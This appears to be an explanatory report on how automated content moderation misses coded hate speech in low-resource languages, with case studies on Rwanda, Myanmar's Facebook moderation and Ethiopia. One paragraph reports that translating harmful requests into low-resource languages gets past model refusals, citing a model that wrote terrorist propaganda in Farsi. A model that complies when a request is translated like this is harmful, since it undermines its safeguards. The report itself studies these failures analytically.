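# How AI Systems and Content Moderation Miss Coded and Local Hate Speech in Low-Resource Languages

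## What coded harmful language is and how filters try to catch it

Coded language is wording whose harmful meaning is clear to some readers but hidden from others or from a filter. Propagandists used it long before the internet. On social media it can also evade moderation, because platforms screen posts largely with software, and software that checks only the literal meaning of a sentence will let coded posts through. The problem is worst in languages with little digital text, where developers have few examples of even open abuse for training filters.

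### "Inyenzi" in Rwanda

In Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, "inyenzi" means cockroach. A glossary in the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross lists three other meanings: a group of refugees who organized in 1959 to overthrow the new regime, a sympathizer of the Rwandan Patriotic Front, and sometimes any Tutsi. The Tutsi were about a tenth of the population. In 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority organized the killing of at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi.

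In *Genocidal Language Games*, the philosopher Lynne Tirrell (2012) traced how the word "cockroach" came to be used for all Tutsi. The RPF, an army of exiled Tutsi, many of them children of families who had fled in 1959, began a war in 1990 for the right to return. The government called its fighters cockroaches because they moved at night and were hard to find by day. For about three years, the word commonly referred to these fighters. Speakers then extended it to all Tutsi, which Tirrell treats as the decisive step. But she also reports that the word was used for a civilian before the war. A Tutsi student whom a mob had chased from school in 1973 sought shelter with a Hutu brother-in-law, who replied that he did not take in cockroaches.

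The extremist newspaper *Kangura* printed a cover with a picture of a machete and the question of which weapons would conquer the inyenzi for good. In *Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* (2003), a trial of three media leaders, the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda found that the paper "meant, and was understood to mean" all Rwandans of Tutsi ethnicity when it used the word "inyenzi". On 28 June 1994, during the genocide, a presenter on the radio station RTLM used the word ten times in ten sentences. The presenter applied it to everyone who had stayed in RPF territory and promised that the army would spare no one.

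Tirrell's explanation focuses on what a word allows people to say and do next. Calling a neighbour a cockroach invites the listener to add that the neighbour hides, breeds, spreads disease and ought to be exterminated. A listener who starts using the word joins the speaker's side, while one who objects risks being called an accomplice. The related word "inzoka" (snake) also implied a method of killing. Rural Rwandans knew to kill a snake by smashing its head and then cutting up the body to be sure, and the priest and journalist André Sibomana, whom Tirrell quotes, saw the same treatment in the mutilation of Tutsi victims.

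On this account, such terms differ from casual insults in five ways. They divide insiders from outsiders. They present the fault as part of the target's nature, so "snob" does not qualify, because a snob can stop being one. They draw their force from an existing system of oppression. They serve several purposes at once, from uniting the speakers to excusing cruelty, and they license action.

Tirrell calls the idea that speech alone caused the genocide absurd, and gives due weight to war, economic collapse and organized militias. Tirrell argues that such talk made killing neighbours thinkable and later directed killers to their victims. Much of the support for this comes from testimony that survivors and convicted killers gave afterwards, which is good evidence of how people understood the words but weaker evidence of how much the words influenced them.

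### Slurs, dehumanizing terms, euphemisms and dog whistles

A slur insults a group through its conventional meaning. McCready (2020) offers a test in *Dogwhistles. Ideology and Trust*: nobody can know what "kraut" means without knowing that it is derogatory, but a person can know what "welfare" means without knowing its racial associations in American politics. A dehumanizing term presents people as animals, vermin, disease, dirt or objects. One example is "inyenzi", which means "cockroaches". The insult lies in the comparison, so the same word can be used innocently to talk about the insects.

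A euphemism is a mild or indirect expression that stands in for a harsher one. During the genocide, organizers urged killers to "finish the work" or "clear the tall trees". A dog whistle is an expression that sends one message to the general public and a second, often hateful, one to an in-group. The categories overlap, and a single post can contain all four, but some are much harder for a filter to catch than others. A company can list slurs in advance, but it cannot add an everyday word like "work" to that list.

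In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, Jennifer Saul (2018) divides dog whistles into overt and covert ones. With an overt dog whistle, the in-group knows it is getting a private message. Saul gives a fairly harmless example from the 2003 State of the Union address, in which George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power" in the American people. Most listeners took this as stock rhetoric, but fundamentalist Christians recognized a phrase for the power of Christ.

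A covert dog whistle influences people who do not notice it. Saul describes a 2005 experiment in which researchers asked one group whether to spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on antipoverty programmes, and asked another group the same question about "violent inner city criminals". When the question included "inner city", people who held negative stereotypes of Black Americans leaned towards prisons and racial liberals leaned against them. Without those words, racial attitudes did not predict the answers. The effect seems to depend on people not noticing the cue. A 1988 campaign advertisement for George H. W. Bush described a violent crime by a Black prisoner on leave but never mentioned race. Among racially resentful voters, seeing more of the advertisement correlated with greater support for Bush, until Jesse Jackson publicly called it racist and the correlation began to decline.

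Covert dog whistles fit the usual definition poorly, because nobody in the audience decodes anything. They are also nearly impossible for a filter to catch. The speaker may not even intend them. Reporters who replayed the 1988 advertisement spread its effect without meaning to, and Saul calls these replays amplifier dog whistles. The words also have many harmless uses. Saul imagines a Black speaker telling a left-wing Black audience, "My mother was on welfare while she did the engineering degree" that lifted the family out of poverty. A rule against the word "welfare" would remove that remark too.

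### Dangerous speech

Susan Benesch, founder of the Dangerous Speech Project, defines dangerous speech by its possible effects, as any speech, text or image that can make an audience more likely to condone or commit violence against another group. It only partly overlaps with hate speech. For example, a false warning that another group is about to attack need not express hatred, but it may do more to start a massacre than an insult would.

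The Dangerous Speech Project's practical guide lists five things to examine when judging whether speech is dangerous: the message, the audience, the speaker, the social and historical context, and the medium. Only inflammatory content and a susceptible audience are always necessary. Dangerous speech often dehumanizes people, but the guide treats dehumanization as neither necessary nor sufficient. Benesch accordingly told Angwin (2023), in *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech*, that nobody can make a list of words that count as dangerous speech.

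According to the guide, dangerous speech is easiest to identify just before an outbreak of violence, because by then it tends to be explicit. Months or years earlier, it is often ambiguous and coded. A filter that needs explicit wording will therefore work best just before violence begins, when there is the least time left to act.

Coded language also changes over time. In the violence after Kenya's December 2007 election, people spoke of "madoadoa" (spots) that had to go. By the 2022 election, others were using a popular song for the same purpose, according to a Swahili specialist, one of 22 experts on AI for low-resource languages interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025). The specialist could not get either the old posts or the new ones to study the shift.

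### Low-resource languages and learning carried over from English

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled examples for training AI, regardless of how many people speak it. Shahid and colleagues count Swahili, with about 100 million speakers, Maghrebi Arabic, with 88 million, and Tamil, with 80 million, as low-resource. German has roughly as many native speakers as Tamil but is among the languages with the most data. Nicholas and Bhatia, in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (2023), also place Bengali and Vietnamese among the languages with less data. Tigrinya and Uyghur have even less. Their longer texts may amount to a handful of Wikipedia articles or parliamentary records, and some of their web text is machine translation full of words that native speakers do not use.

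Software can moderate low-resource languages at all because models transfer what they learn in one language to another. Around 2018, platforms generally trained a separate classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as hateful and not hateful, for each language and each type of harm. Many have since moved to large multilingual models, which learn from many languages at once and which developers then tune for moderation. Nicholas and Bhatia explain transfer with a Turkish example. A model's training text may never connect "yağmur" (rain) with "şemsiye" (umbrella), but if the model has matched each word to its English counterpart, it connects them through the English link between rain and umbrellas.

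Models can also carry mistakes from English into other languages. English texts associate doves with peace, but the Basque word for dove, "uso", is often used as a homophobic insult. A model that interprets Basque through English may therefore miss the insult. Nicholas and Bhatia offer this as an illustration rather than a test result, but it is plausible for a model whose training text is up to 90% English.

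Text preparation adds to the difficulty caused by a lack of examples. Before a model processes a sentence, software splits the words into pieces, and some systems also strip endings to reach a stem. Methods designed around English do this badly for Tamil, Swahili or Quechua, where one root can have thousands of forms. Shahid and colleagues cite a Tamil word for nipples, often used in sexual harassment, that a stemmer reduces to the word for "sprout", so the filter misses the abuse.

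Many people type their language in Latin letters, and tools for collecting posts often mislabel the text as English. The same happens with code-switching, the mixing of two or more languages within a conversation or sentence. Dialect differences can also lead platforms to remove posts wrongly. Palestinian activists have said that platforms took down posts documenting human rights abuses because of a word that another Arabic-speaking community associates with a terror group.

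These accounts date from 2023 to 2025 and concern weaker models than those of late 2026. Only tests in each language can show how much of the gap newer models have closed.

### The moderation chain

Suppose someone posts a message in Kinyarwanda that calls on neighbours to "finish the work". On a large platform, the message may go through up to five moderation stages, though companies arrange them differently and skip some.

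The check that takes the least computing power is a keyword match, which compares the post with a list of banned terms. The list leaves out "work" for the reason already given. Even listing actual slurs can block harmless posts, because some also appear in ordinary words. The Burmese "kalar", a slur against Muslims, is also part of the word for chickpea.

A classifier then scores how likely the post is to break a rule. The company sets two thresholds. The system automatically removes posts that score above the higher one and sends posts that score between the two to a person. The score depends on labelled examples, so if no annotator ever marked "work" as a call to kill, a post that uses the word that way will score low.

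A general-purpose language model can do better here. Moderators can give it the written policy along with the post and ask for a decision with reasons. Nicholas and Bhatia noted in 2023 that vendors were already selling moderation built on GPT-4. The model may well have learned from histories of the genocide what "work" meant in 1994. That helps with well-known codes, but not with one coined last month in a language with few texts, because no histories explain it yet.

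Human reviewers mostly handle posts that earlier stages flag or users report, so a post with a low score and no reports may never reach one. Companies also spread their staff and money unevenly. Shahid and colleagues cite a 2021 report that Meta, the owner of Facebook, spent 87% of its global misinformation budget on the United States, home to 10% of its users. The last stage is the appeal, in which a user asks for a second decision on a removed post or on a reported post that stayed up. At Meta, a very small number of these cases go on to the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions. A user can appeal against a post that stayed up only if someone understood it and reported it, and by then the post has been online for some time.

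### Counting the errors

Under-enforcement is leaving up content that breaks the rules, and over-enforcement is removing content that doesn't. Researchers measure the two with recall and precision. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts in some language, of which 100 are hateful. A classifier flags 80 posts, and 60 of those are hateful.

- Precision, the share of flagged items that are truly harmful: 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75
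- Recall, the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags: 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60
- F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful posts that are flagged. It runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of the two, so a system needs both to be high to score well. Accuracy is a poor measure when harmful posts are rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts were harmful, a filter that flagged nothing would still classify 9,900 correctly.

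Now suppose 30 of the 100 hateful posts are coded, and all 60 posts the filter catches come from the other 70. Recall is 0.86 for open hatred and zero for coded hatred, a difference hidden by the overall recall of 0.60. The company might respond by blocking the code word. If that word also appears in 270 harmless posts, the filter catches the 30 coded posts but removes the 270 harmless ones too. Recall rises to 0.90, but precision drops to 0.24 because most of the removed posts are harmless, and the F1 score drops to 0.38.

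### Three kinds of knowledge, two kinds of failure

Avoiding that trade-off takes three kinds of knowledge, which a longer word list alone cannot provide. Language knowledge is the ability to read the language, script, dialect or mixture used in a post. Code knowledge is knowing that an ordinary-looking word has a second, harmful meaning. Situational knowledge is knowing who is speaking, about whom and during what events, well enough to tell which meaning the speaker intends.

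A person can know a language without knowing its coded terms. According to a survivor whom Tirrell quotes, militiamen in Rwanda's Bugesera region killed Tutsi boys between 1990 and 1992 after accusing them of hiding rebel spies, and many of the boys, though Rwandan, did not know that "cockroach" could refer to people. A sentence can also be dangerous without containing a coded term or an insult. In May 1994, saying "She's Tutsi" could lead to the woman's protection or her murder, depending on who said it to whom.

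Courts have struggled with the same problem, even with far more time to consider it. Léon Mugesera, a Rwandan propagandist, gave a speech against the Tutsi in 1992 and fled to Canada. *Words That Can Kill*, a study of the speech, describes how the exact meaning of its Kinyarwanda terms, and doubts about the French translation, became crucial to the decision to deport him. Canada deported him in January 2012, more than nineteen years after the speech.

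The failures described so far occur when a system does not recognize harmful text that people write. A language model can also produce harmful text itself. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but a model that refuses in English may comply in another language, and people have bypassed refusals by translating requests into low-resource languages. Nicholas and Bhatia report that when testers working for OpenAI asked a model for terrorist recruitment propaganda, it refused in English and complied in Farsi. Researchers measure this second failure by how often a model carries out harmful requests, so a good F1 score on detecting hateful posts does not show that a model will refuse to write them. The two failures are connected through guard models, which are classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of a language model. A guard model that cannot recognize a Tigrinya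 slur in a user's post will not stop one in a chatbot's answer either.

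## Myanmar: anti-Muslim speech on Facebook, 2017 to 2026

In May 2017 Facebook deleted harmless posts in Myanmar about chairs and split peas because it matched the letters of an anti-Muslim slur without checking what the words meant. From late August the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya into Bangladesh. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in the west of this largely Buddhist country. Posts that called for killing them stayed online during the expulsions, largely because Facebook had too few people and too little software that could read Burmese.

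### Facebook in Myanmar before 2017

The fullest account of the period comes from a UN fact-finding mission. It published its main conclusions in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018) and the details in a much longer companion paper for the Council.

Until 2011 Myanmar's military rulers censored the media heavily, and few people could afford to go online. Then the government opened the telephone market, and mobile subscriptions rose from about 1 per 100 people in 2010 to 96 per 100 in 2016. Shopkeepers offered to set up a Facebook account for customers who bought a smartphone, and phone companies charged less for data used on Facebook than for other data. The president's office and the army released their news on the site. By 2018 experts estimated that it had about 20 million active users in the country, and the mission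 wrote that for most of them Facebook was the internet.

Hatred of the Rohingya was older than this boom. Most Rohingya lived in Rakhine State. For months before violence broke out there in June 2012, a local nationalist party, groups of radical monks and some officials campaigned against them through publications, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops. The government counted 192 deaths that year, and the violence displaced more than 140,000 people. The government blamed fighting between communities, but the UN Human Rights Council mission found that there had been a plan to instigate violence.

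Local groups warned Facebook early. A co-founder of MIDO, a Myanmar civil society organization, briefed company executives at conferences in November 2012 and October 2013, then emailed to ask for a way to get urgent posts reviewed. The executives never responded, according to myanmarinternet.info's *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), which was written by people involved in the warnings. Facebook did act on individual examples. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018), a Reuters investigation, reports that the company removed a Burmese page whose name promised genocide against all Muslims after the researcher Matt Schissler alerted officials to it in 2014. The investigation also found that only two of Facebook's reviewers could speak Burmese in early 2015, and that before then most of the people reviewing Burmese posts spoke English.

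### The "kalar" removals of May 2017

People in Myanmar mostly use "kalar" for people of Indian origin and things connected with their culture, though it can refer to foreigners in general. Buddhist nationalists have also made it a slur against Muslims. In May 2017, users noticed that Facebook was deleting posts containing the word and temporarily barring their authors. One person quoted in AFP's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry* lost access after using the word in a joke about eating Indian bean soup while sitting in a chair.

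Several ordinary Burmese words contain the same string of characters as the slur "kalar", including the words for chair ("kalar htaing"), split peas or chickpeas ("kalar pae"), camel and curtain. Burmese writers don't put a space after every word as English writers do, so software can't easily tell where one word stops and the next begins. A program that searches only for the string will find "kalar" inside the word for chair, much as a crude English filter finds "ass" inside "class". The string can also form across two separate words, such as "ku", which means cure, and "la", which marks a question. Facebook removed a post for this reason when a man asked his friends where he could get his bad back cured, according to Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship*.

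A string match also can't distinguish people who use a slur from people who talk about it. The writer Aung Kaung Myat warned friends in a post that Facebook was deleting the word. Facebook deleted the post and barred him from posting, liking or sharing for 24 hours. Global Voices found that posts criticizing the slur or criticizing nationalists had also disappeared. Some users deliberately wrote about chairs and pea curry to see what would happen. Two others organized a protest event called "We own Kalar" and complained that Facebook took no action against fake accounts that spread abuse.

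Facebook did not reply to AFP's questions, so its use of a keyword match is inferred from which posts disappeared. The inference is strong, because it is hard to think of another rule that would single out posts about curtains, camels and back pain. A policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute describes the episode as a mass takedown by keyword.

Facebook's written policy on "kalar" was more careful than its enforcement. Richard Allan, a vice president for policy, explained in *Hard Questions* (2017), a post on the company's news site, that moderators should remove the word when someone used it to attack a person or group and leave it alone otherwise. He admitted that Facebook had struggled to apply the rule, "mainly due to the challenges of understanding the context", but wrote that it had since got it right. He also warned that it would be a long time before the company could rely on AI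 for such judgments. The Oversight Board later considered a similar ambiguity in a Burmese post about China.

### What a keyword filter can achieve

Nobody outside Facebook knows how many of the deleted posts were attacks, but invented figures can show how the method behaves. Suppose 1,000 posts contain the string "kalar". In 150 of them the author attacks Muslims, 600 contain the string only within unrelated words such as the Burmese word for "chair", and 250 use "kalar" neutrally or discuss the slur. Deleting all 1,000 removes every attack among them, but only 15% of the deleted posts are attacks, which is the filter's precision.

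One user, Zin Win Htet, proposed at the time that the filter check the characters next to the string and skip known words such as "chair" and "split peas". In the example, this would spare the 600 unrelated posts and raise precision to 150 ÷ 400, or 37.5%. The filter would still delete five harmless posts for every three attacks.

Global Voices predicted that people would respell or replace the word, as users of Chinese platforms had done to get around keyword censorship. If half the attackers do this, the filter catches 75 attacks but still deletes all 250 neutral posts, because people who use the word neutrally keep the normal spelling. Precision drops to 75 ÷ 325, about 23%, and recall drops to 50%.

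| Filter (invented figures) | Posts removed | Attacks among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes every post with the string | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 100% |
| Skips unrelated words | 400 | 150 | 37.5% | 100% |
| Skips unrelated words, and half the attackers respell | 325 | 75 | about 23% | 50% |

Even these figures overstate how well the filter works. They leave out attacks that never contained the string, and they hold only if nobody turns one of the exempted words into an insult. People in Myanmar had already done that with the word for camel.

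### Parables, puns and a hidden network

"Kalar-oak" means camel when written as one word, but "oak" also means group, so a reader can take it as "group of kalar". The insult draws on a parable in which a camel takes up more and more of a merchant's tent until the merchant has to leave. At a media event on 8 September 2017, two weeks into the army's operations against the Rohingya, the moderator told this story in connection with them and then called Islam a disease. The office of the army's commander-in-chief posted this excerpt on its official Facebook page, where it drew almost 10,000 reactions and over 6,000 shares before Facebook deleted it in August 2018. A filter that exempts "camel" to protect posts about animals would also exempt these insults.

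The UN Human Rights Council mission documented other expressions that contain no slur. One is "west gate", which refers to Rakhine State and the border with Bangladesh. In October 2016 a well-known meteorologist with over 1.5 million followers called on the people of Myanmar to unite and secure the west gate against a common enemy. Commenters replied with calls to uproot and eradicate the Rohingya. The post had 47,000 reactions and was still online in August 2018. To judge it, a moderator would have needed to know what "west gate" meant (code knowledge) and that militants had attacked border posts a few days earlier (situational knowledge). The mission noted that fables and allegories made some potentially dangerous posts hard to detect.

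The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that gathers evidence for criminal cases, examined 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017 for *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024). Most of the pages had no visible link to the army, and some were about celebrities and popular culture. But many shared administrators, posted from the same IP addresses and carried the same material, sometimes within minutes of each other. The investigators concluded that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the military. They counted 10,485 items of hate speech on it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024).

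Even a moderator fluent in Burmese could not have known from one of these posts alone that it came from the army. The evidence was in account records, which only Facebook had.

### Reuters' 2018 investigation

Reuters, working with the Human Rights Center at the UC Berkeley School of Law, collected more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims that were on Facebook in early August 2018. Almost all were in Burmese, and most were explicit rather than coded. Users called Muslims dogs or maggots and urged others to shoot or exterminate them. Some of the material had been up for six years. Facebook's rules already prohibited comparing ethnic groups to animals, and in April 2018 its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had told US senators that the company was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers.

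The reporters went looking for hateful posts, so their total can't be used to estimate how common such posts were or what share Facebook missed. But the posts they found are evidence that openly violent text could stay up for years. One that Stecklow quoted, from December 2013, called for treating "kalars" as Hitler treated the Jews. It was still up after the mass removals of May 2017 and after Allan's assurance that the company now enforced the rule correctly. Facebook seems to have fixed mainly the deletion of harmless posts.

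A company official told Reuters that the way fonts often displayed Burmese script made it hard for Facebook's systems to identify slurs. Many people in Myanmar at the time typed with Zawgyi, a font that assigns characters to different codes from those in Unicode, the international standard. Two sentences can look the same on a screen but be stored as different codes, so software built for one system will misread parts of text written in the other.

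Facebook also offered to translate Burmese posts into English. In August 2017 a user urged people to kill every kalar they saw in Myanmar and leave none alive. Facebook translated this as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The company told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistake doesn't prove that its detector also misread the post. But anyone who relied on the translation would have had no reason to report the post.

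Translations into Burmese also contained errors. In April 2018, Facebook published a Burmese version of its enforcement guidelines in which a sentence about taking its role in preventing abuse seriously read "we take our role seriously by abusing our services", according to Arab News' *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after anti-Rohingya posts* (2018).

Reporting a post to Facebook did not guarantee its removal. The UN investigators reported one post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it didn't break the rules. In the post, a user called a human rights defender a Muslim and a "national traitor" for supposedly cooperating with the investigators. Users shared it over 1,000 times, and commenters explicitly called for the man's death. The post was removed several weeks later, after the investigators turned to a personal contact at the company, but months after that they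 found at least 16 copies still circulating. The UN Human Rights Council paper doesn't establish whether people or software rejected the four reports.

### Online hate and the violence of 2017

There is strong evidence, including preserved posts and records of who ran the pages, that the army and its allies spread hatred on Facebook. It is much harder to show how far those posts led anyone to attack the Rohingya.

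In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, the chair of the UN mission, said social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict, Time reported. The mission's written findings later that year were more cautious. The mission had "no doubt" that hate speech, including on Facebook, had raised tension and helped create a climate in which people might become more receptive to calls for violence. But it wrote that the extent to which Facebook posts had increased violence still needed independent and thorough research. It had information suggesting that the link was "more than circumstantial", such as hateful sermons in places that were later attacked and peaks in online hate around outbreaks of violence. These peaks are ambiguous evidence, because violence can also cause a surge in posts.

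The clearest sequence began on 30 June 2014, when an online news report named two Muslim teashop owners in Mandalay and accused them of raping a Buddhist woman. The nationalist monk Wirathu reposted it on Facebook with a warning that all Burmans must be ready. Riots began the next day and two people died. The woman reportedly admitted later to making up the accusation. The authorities blocked Facebook in the city to contain the violence, so they at least believed that posts were feeding it. But the report was already public when Wirathu shared it, and the main evidence that his repost mattered is its timing.

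In 2017 the main attackers were soldiers. After militants from the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army killed 12 members of the security forces on 25 August, the army began what it called clearance operations. The UN fact-finding mission concluded that more than 10,000 people died in these operations, and that the army's tactics were consistent enough to point to a unified command. Military orders can therefore explain why units entered the villages without any influence from Facebook posts, though the posts may help explain why some civilians joined in and why the army became more popular with the Buddhist majority.

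Rohingya survivors told the investigators that soldiers called them "kalar" during beatings and rapes. One police officer posted that he had long wanted to kill "these 'Kalar'" and had finally been able to. Like the testimony from Rwanda, this evidence shows how the attackers understood the word, but not where they learned it or whether they would have acted differently without Facebook.

Better evidence would require data on who saw which posts, and where. The mission asked Facebook for figures on hate speech in Myanmar, but the company said it could not provide them. Facebook preserved the data from the army-linked pages it removed in August 2018, although it had told the mission in June that its policies did not allow this.

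### What Facebook changed

In 2018, Facebook banned Wirathu, two other monks and the nationalist organization MaBaTha, and added Burmese-speaking reviewers. The UN Human Rights Council mission noted that Facebook was removing hate speech faster from April. On 27 August, the day the mission announced its main findings, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages with almost 12 million followers between them. It also banned 20 individuals and organizations, including the commander-in-chief. The next day it switched off Burmese translation. A spokeswoman said it did so because of the Reuters article and complaints from users. The company admitted that it had been "too slow to prevent misinformation and hate" in Myanmar.

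Facebook found only 13% of the content it removed in the last quarter of 2017 before a user reported it. The Toda Peace Institute applied that share to the 64,000 removals in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018 and estimated that Facebook's systems found at most 2,000 to 3,000 violations a month in late 2017. This is a rough upper bound, since it combines figures from different periods. In its response to an independent human rights assessment, published in November 2018, Facebook reported that it had set up a team for Myanmar and improved its proactive detection. It hired its first staff from Myanmar in early 2019, at least four years after local groups began asking for local expertise.

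Despite the reported improvement, the campaign group Global Witness called Facebook's ability to detect hate speech in Burmese "abysmally poor" in March 2022 (Strangio, 2022, *Facebook Fails to Detect Hate Speech Against Rohingya, Report Claims*). By then, many organizations that had monitored the platform in Myanmar had closed or moved to other work after the military coup of February 2021.

### The audit of 2025 and 2026

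Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. From August 2025 to July 2026, the organization's researchers looked for public posts that international law would allow or require a state to restrict. They used the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN framework that weighs context, speaker, intent, content, reach and likelihood of harm. Its threshold is higher than that of Facebook's own rules, so the posts would generally have broken those rules too. The researchers found 612 posts, including 232 on Facebook, the only platform where they tested moderation. More than half of the Facebook posts targeted the Rohingya.

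They first watched each post for a month without intervening. By the end, 132 of the 232 (57%) had disappeared. They then reported the other 100 through Facebook's ordinary reporting tool, from accounts inside Myanmar that had no visible link to the organization. Facebook accepted 3 reports, rejected 89 and never decided the other 8. The researchers appealed against all 89 rejections, and 13 more posts came down. That left 84 posts, or 36% of the original 232, still online. (The audit's flowchart misprints one total. With 97 posts left after the first reports, 135 had gone, not 140.)

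The 3% acceptance rate does not apply to user reports in general. These 100 posts had remained online through a month of automated checks and possible reports by other people, so they were probably harder cases than the average reported post, or posts that Facebook had already decided to leave up.

The table gives the results by type of speech. The shares in the second column add up to more than 100% because almost two-thirds of the posts fell into several categories.

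| Type of speech | Share of the 232 posts | Gone within a month | Removed after a report or appeal | Still online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mockery of identity and slurs | 75% | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Collective guilt (a whole group as criminals or terrorists) | 61% | 59% | 2% | 39% |
| Fabricated events, quotes or context | 22% | 47% | 11% | 42% |
| Dehumanization | 14% | 59% | 16% | 25% |
| Sexualized or gender-based humiliation | 5% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
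| Incitement to imminent physical harm | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last row looks alarming but represents only two or three posts (1% of 232). Human Rights Myanmar saw no clear pattern across the categories. Within a month, 59% of slurs and 59% of claims of collective guilt were gone, although slurs might be expected to disappear more often because claims of collective guilt need no forbidden word. The categories also overlap, which makes even this comparison hard to interpret, because a post that called all Rohingya terrorists may have disappeared because of a slur in the next sentence.

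Explicit incitement was rare partly because the researchers reported especially dangerous posts at once and left them out of the data. All of those posts were incitement, but including them would not have changed the ranking of the categories, according to the audit. On Telegram and TikTok, 13% of the posts that the researchers collected contained incitement. Facebook may remove such posts sooner, or people who write them may prefer the other platforms, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. A system that looks mainly for threats and violent words would miss most of the speech in this collection.

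The timing of the rejections was also regular. Across more than 100 submissions, Facebook turned down most reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the researchers sent them, and most appeals exactly 156 hours after. Accepted reports and appeals showed no such regularity. Human Rights Myanmar says a backlog may have led Facebook to reject reports automatically at a deadline, without any human or automated assessment, but it also acknowledges innocent explanations, such as processing decisions in batches. The timing suggests a scheduled process, but a schedule could just as well have released decisions that reviewers had made earlier, and only Meta could confirm which happened.

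The audit's sample is also not representative of hate speech in Myanmar, because the researchers found posts through keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and tips from other groups. They could not tell who had deleted a post, since Facebook shows the same notice whether its software, a reviewer responding to a user's report, or the person who posted it took it down. The 57% is therefore the most that Facebook could have removed in the first month. There is no comparable sample from before January 2025, so the audit cannot show whether Meta's decision that month to reduce proactive moderation made any difference.

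Country figures from Meta would help with several of these problems. The UN mission called for them in 2018, but Meta still publishes only global enforcement data. The figures would also be needed to check for the opposite error, deleting harmless posts. The researchers began with posts they had already judged hateful, so their results bear on recall but not precision. Facebook might now be catching more Burmese hate speech than in 2017 while still deleting posts about chairs, and this audit would not have detected the deletions.

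## Ethiopia: Facebook posts during the Tigray war

During Ethiopia's war of 2020 to 2022, Facebook had reviewers who could read Amharic, the country's federal working language, and direct contact with local organizations that understood what posts meant. In October 2021 an anonymous page accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, of helping to massacre people. His son repeatedly reported the posts, and some of those organizations flagged them too. By the son's account, eight days after gunmen killed his father, Facebook replied that the posts broke its rules.

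### The war and Facebook's place in Ethiopian news

The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), a party from the northern region of Tigray, dominated Ethiopia's ruling coalition from 1991 until Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in 2018. The TPLF refused to join Abiy's new party and held its own regional election in September 2020, which the federal government declared void. On 4 November, Abiy announced that Tigrayan forces had attacked army bases, and he sent in troops. The fighting later spread to the neighbouring Amhara and Afar regions. Amnesty International's *A death sentence for my father* (2023), a study of Facebook's part in the war, cites an estimate of up to 600,000 civilian deaths. Amnesty found that all sides committed war crimes. A truce ended the war in November 2022, but Gathimba (2026) reports in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that it has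 since collapsed.

Amnesty has joined a lawsuit against Meta as an interested party, and one of the people suing works for Amnesty, so it is not a neutral source on the company. Its report is still the best source for much of what follows, because its researchers interviewed victims' families, a former moderator and local partners of Meta.

Facebook had about 6.4 million users in Ethiopia in 2021, roughly 5% of the population and about a third as many as in Myanmar. But posts also reached many people without accounts. Befekadu Hailu, who runs an Ethiopian digital rights organization, told Amnesty International that journalists got their information from Facebook because the country lacked strong media institutions. In October 2019 the opposition leader Jawar Mohammed posted that the government wanted to withdraw the police guarding his house. Protests broke out across the Oromia region, and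 86 people died in two days. Jawar then posted an appeal to clear the roadblocks and make peace, and the violence soon stopped. He also led a protest movement and had helped found a television network, so his words probably reached people outside Facebook too.

The day after the war began, the government cut off internet and telephone service in Tigray, so people there could hardly have seen the posts about them, let alone reported them. Tigrayans living elsewhere in Ethiopia could see and report the posts, and some of their neighbours were reading them too.

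### From "junta" to any Tigrayan

People used coded terms for ethnic groups before the war. After gunmen killed the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundesa in June 2020, calls for revenge spread on Facebook, and some used "settlers" to mean the Amhara, another large ethnic group. At least 177 people died in the mob violence and police crackdown that followed. Facebook translated its rules into Amharic and Oromo soon afterwards.

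Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty researcher who spoke in a personal capacity, recalled that Abiy first used the word "junta" during the war and that people then applied it to anyone they believed to be Tigrayan, even in ordinary conversation. The meaning of "inyenzi" had widened in the same way in Rwanda, from an armed group to a whole people. Because "junta" ordinarily means a group that has seized power, a keyword filter for it would also catch news about military governments and criticism of the TPLF's leaders.

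The use of "daytime hyena" changed in a similar way. Abiy had used it for TPLF leaders before the war, and a former Facebook moderator whom Amnesty International calls Taye said that other Ethiopians then began using it for Tigrayans. Without this history, a reader can see that the phrase compares people to animals but not which people it refers to.

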